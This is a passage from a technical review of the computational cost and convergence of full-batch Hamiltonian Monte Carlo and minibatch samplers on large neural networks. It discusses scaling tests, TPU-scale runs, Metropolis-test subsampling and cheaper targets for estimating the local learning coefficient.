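A factor of 10 is small for a network 10,000 times larger. Using a million data points instead of 10,000 multiplies the computation for each gradient by 100, so in this idealised case the size of the dataset is the bigger obstacle.

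Sampling cost may well grow faster with model size for singular posteriors than for the idealised target, though nobody has derived the rate. In the cross, moving along one coordinate changes the curvature in the others, which doesn't happen in the idealised target. A larger network has more directions in which a chain can enter a narrow arm, and one step size has to suit them all.

Two experiments suggest that the computation required depends on a network's shape and activation function as well as its number of weights. Dinh and colleagues kept the step size and path length fixed and made their networks wider (from 10 to 400 hidden units) or deeper (from one to four layers of 20 units). The acceptance rate always fell as the networks grew, and it fell fastest with ReLU and leaky ReLU activations. For the same number of weights, wide networks generally had lower acceptance rates than deep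 ones.

Barbier and colleagues measured how many HMC iterations a chain started from random weights needs to find the network that generated the data. When the output weights were all equal, or were each +1 or −1, the iteration count fitted exponential growth with input dimension better than a power law. With Gaussian output weights, neither fit was clearly better. An LLC chain starts at w*, so it skips this search, but a similar barrier inside the localised posterior could make the computation grow far faster than d^(5/4).

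### A scaling test up to a million weights

Zambon and colleagues compared HMC with minibatch samplers on ReLU classifiers of three sizes, all on one Nvidia RTX 4500 Ada GPU. They used five training examples per weight, so the arithmetic in a full gradient grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. Each chain started from weights that had already equilibrated. They tuned each sampler to move the weights as far as possible in a given time, while keeping the approximate samplers within the accuracy limit.

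| Weights | Examples | HMC, seconds per draw | Controlled Langevin, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,160 | 55,800 | 0.0028 | 0.0016 |
| 101,610 | 508,050 | 0.051 | 0.0016 |
| 1,006,110 | 5,030,550 | 3.2 | 0.033 |

(The Langevin times leave out the periodic measurement of batch noise.)

HMC had an advantage at the two smaller sizes because the GPU processes a small dataset in parallel, so using a batch instead of the full dataset saves little time. At the largest size, HMC hardly moved from its starting point, while controlled Langevin dynamics and SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning both reached a stationary state.

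One full gradient for the largest network takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations, or most of a second on that card. A 3.2-second draw therefore probably contained only a few leapfrog steps, too few for HMC to show an advantage over a random walk.

The compute needed for full gradients can't be the whole explanation. SGHMC, a minibatch sampler with momentum, also failed to move at the largest size, even though its steps were as fast as those of the two samplers that succeeded. Both of those samplers use gradient information to set a separate scale for each weight. HMC can do this through its mass matrix, so a better choice of masses might let it work on larger models.

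Apart from the increase in dimension, the test also became harder with size because the penalty on large weights became weaker. This penalty acts like a spring centred on zero, and its strength corresponds to γ ≈ 900 for the smallest network but only 10 for the largest, so flat directions were more than nine times as wide in the largest network. LLC estimation would be harder still, because with t = n / log n and γ = 1, the rule for quadratic directions implies about twice as many steps to cross a flat direction as in this test, at each of the three sizes.

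### Full-batch HMC on hundreds of chips

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used HMC on an image classifier as a research tool and did not propose it as a practical method. The classifier was a 20-layer ResNet, the standard version of which has about 270,000 weights. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which raised the acceptance rate. They divided 40,960 small CIFAR-10 images evenly among 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's machine-learning chips.

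Each draw took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour. They made each path a quarter of a cycle for a direction that only the prior confines, arguing that the prior largely determines the posterior's width in large networks. They chose the step size of 0.00001 by tuning. In a separate trial, the average acceptance probability was 72 per cent at that step size and 46 per cent at one five times as large. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept 240, or 720 in total. The sampling took more than 60 million passes through the data, whereas ordinary training took 500.

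In an LLC estimate, the spring replaces the prior. At γ = 1 the spring is weaker than their prior, which lengthens the path, but raising the temperature from 1 to log n allows longer steps. With both changes, the path would be about 48,000 leapfrog steps long, and each draw would still take most of an hour on the same hardware.

Izmailov and colleagues also sampled a text classifier trained on film reviews. Each draw required 24,836 leapfrog steps but took only 105 seconds, and they kept 1,200 draws.

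The evidence for convergence is mixed. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted class probabilities on the image task and 98 per cent on the text task, but Vehtari and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold of 1.01. Most individual weights showed no sign of poor convergence, but some had very large R-hat values, so the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

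*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the same draws and found that the chains' predictions also differed. On some kinds of corrupted image, accuracy differed between chains by up to 8 per cent, noticeably more than it varied within a chain. One of the three chains was less robust than the others to every corruption tested.

These failures matter less for an LLC estimate if the chains still give similar average losses. A chain can miss many equivalent settings of the weights and still give the correct average loss. But R-hat for the predictions doesn't show whether the chains' average losses agree, so an LLC user should compute R-hat for the loss itself.

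Memory is easier to deal with than computation. *Scaling Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks with Symmetric Splitting* (Cobb and Jalaian, 2020) describes a method that divides the dataset into parts and applies each part's gradient in turn, in a symmetric order that keeps the path reversible. This lets one GPU run HMC over a dataset too large to process at once. But every path still uses every example, and Sommer and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to its settings.

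Numerical precision also becomes a problem. Izmailov and colleagues found that sampling at low temperatures required 64-bit arithmetic, which their TPUs did not support. In a network with 100 million weights, the kinetic energy is about 50 million, and near that value adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers differ by 4. The acceptance test depends on energy differences of about 1, so at least the energy sums need higher precision.

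### Why the Metropolis test needs nearly all the data

One compromise is to simulate each path on a minibatch and use the full dataset only for the acceptance test. Zambon and colleagues tested this version of HMC, drawing a new batch for each path. It is exact in the limit, but it performed worst at every network size.

The reason is that the path conserves the batch's energy and not the full dataset's. If the change in loss between the two ends of the path has standard deviation s across examples, the energy error on the full dataset is about

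ts/√b

For the largest network, with t = 1,000,000 and b ≈ 50,000, keeping this error near 1 requires s to be about 0.0002, so the path has to stop almost immediately. Izmailov and colleagues cite Betancourt's argument that HMC and data subsampling are fundamentally incompatible.

*Neural Network Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) avoids subsampling for the same reason and instead trains a separate neural network to approximate the gradient. That network needs one output for each model parameter, so the method suits models with few parameters.

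Could the test itself use a subset? The bias this causes is small only if the noise in the exponent is small. Suppose that all d directions have equal curvature, that MALA uses its most efficient step size, and that the variance of one example's gradient is about equal to the curvature of the loss. A step then changes the loss of individual examples by amounts with variance s² ≈ 2.7d^(2/3)/t. For a subset drawn without replacement, the noise in the exponent has variance t²s²(1/b − 1/n). Setting this to 1 gives

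b/n = 1 / (1 + log n / (2.7d^(2/3)))

With a million data points, the acceptance test needs 95 per cent of the data for a network with 1,000 weights and 99.95 per cent for one with a million. It needs less if the network fits its data almost perfectly, because the loss then varies less between examples.

If the noise is normal with a known variance σ², subtracting σ²/2 from the exponent makes the test valid again. But this lowers the acceptance rate, so σ still has to be about 1 or less. Another approach is to run the test only once every many minibatch steps, which reduces the average computation per step. Izmailov and colleagues mention a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues that does this and is exact in the limit. Noise still builds up between tests, which limits how far the chain can go before the next one.

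### Samplers that drop the test

Recent work on sampling neural networks has mostly dropped the Metropolis test. Sommer and colleagues use microcanonical Langevin dynamics, in which a particle moves at constant speed while the gradient and random noise change only its direction. They start several chains from separately trained networks. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, with two full gradients per step, so the amount of computation is known in advance. Their method was up to ten times faster than approaches based on NUTS, with equal or better predictions.

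The Metropolis test is left out because it forces the sampler to take smaller steps on larger networks. Without the test, the bias depends on the energy error per weight, so the step size is tuned to keep the variance of that error at a target, which is lowered from 0.5 to 0.1 during warm-up.

These settings may be too loose for LLC estimation. For leapfrog paths on a quadratic loss, the relative bias in λ̂ is about the square root of this variance. If something similar holds for their integrator, a variance of 0.1 would make the estimate more than 30 per cent too high. Reducing the bias to 1 per cent would require a variance of 0.0001, which for leapfrog means steps about six times shorter, regardless of the number of weights.

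The same calculation suggests that the Metropolis test makes little difference for large networks. If all directions have equal curvature and HMC uses its most efficient step size, the bias without the test is below 1 per cent for networks of more than about 8,000 weights. Real curvatures are far from equal, so the error in the steepest few directions can be much larger. But if the energy error per weight is very small, most of the benefit of an exact sampler comes from its full-data gradients.

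*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) finds that simply using minibatch gradients in microcanonical Langevin dynamics has pitfalls, and develops variants to deal with them. These variants use neither full-data gradients nor the Metropolis test, so an LLC estimate made with them would need the same checks as one made with SGLD.

### What has run and what has converged

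The table collects the full-data runs. Only those by Furman and Lau and Barajas-Solano estimated the LLC.

| Sampler and source | Weights | Examples | Hardware | Outcome | Evidence of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALA, Furman and Lau | 800 | 100 to 100,000 | CPU | Estimates matched SGLD's | None reported |
| HMC, Barbier and colleagues | about 11,000 | similar to the number of weights | – | Ran from a start near the target | Test errors agreed with theory |
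| HMC, Zambon and colleagues | 11,160 | 55,800 | 1 GPU | Competitive | Averages within about 2% of another sampler's |
| NUTS, Barajas-Solano | 20,601, as reported | 256 | – | Consistent estimates | None reported |
| HMC, Zambon and colleagues | 101,610 | 508,050 | 1 GPU | Competitive | No independent check |
| HMC, Izmailov and colleagues | about 270,000 | 40,960 | 512 TPUs | 720 draws | Good for most predictions, poor for some weights |
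| HMC, Zambon and colleagues | 1,006,110 | 5,030,550 | 1 GPU | Barely moved | None |

The evidence is best for the two networks with about 11,000 weights, because in each case the results agreed with something other than HMC. But the chains started near the target or from trained weights, so they may have missed other regions.

### Cheaper targets

Sampling only some of a network's weights and holding the rest fixed can reduce the computation. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) fits a simple approximation to the posterior and uses it to reduce the number of parameters that HMC has to sample. In one problem the reduced set was still large, so the paper started ten chains around the approximation's mean to speed up convergence.

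Freezing weights saves only some of the computation, because the gradient for one attention head still requires running the rest of the network on every example. If the sampled component is at the end of the network, the user can instead compute its inputs once and store them. Murfet and colleagues sampled only the last two layers of their network, which makes this possible.

A component's λ is also a different quantity from the whole network's. It can't exceed the whole network's λ, but the components' values don't add up to it. For the loss w₁²w₂² at the origin, freezing either weight at zero makes the loss flat in the other, so each weight alone has λ = 0, while together they have λ = 1/2. For (w₁ + w₂)², each weight alone has λ = 1/2, and so does the pair.

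Using a smaller dataset reduces compute more. If λ = 100 and the sampler uses a fixed random subset of 10,000 examples from a million, with t lowered to match, HMC needs about 800 times less compute by the earlier calculation. The random error from the gap between training and population loss rises only from about 1.9 to 2.3. A larger problem is that w* no longer minimises the training loss on the subset, which makes the estimate about 11 per cent too low in a regular model with noisy labels. Using the same subset for every checkpoint would remove part of this error from comparisons, and repeating the estimate with another subset would show how much the result depends on the choice.

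In deep linear networks with a squared loss, exact gradients don't require the whole dataset at all. The network computes Wx, where W is the product of its weight matrices, so its loss is

L_n = constant + average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖²

up to a scale factor, where Ŵ is the least-squares solution. The average depends on the data only through the covariance matrix of the inputs. One can therefore replace any dataset, even one with noisy labels, by as many artificial examples as the network has inputs, without changing the loss or its gradient.

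For a network with ten layers of width 3,200, or about 100 million weights, a full-data gradient then takes as much compute as a gradient on a batch of 3,200 examples. Computing 100,000 gradients takes about half an hour, instead of the week it would take with a million examples. HMC may need many more than 100,000 gradients at a special parameter, but comparing it directly with SGLD where λ is known is feasible even at this size.
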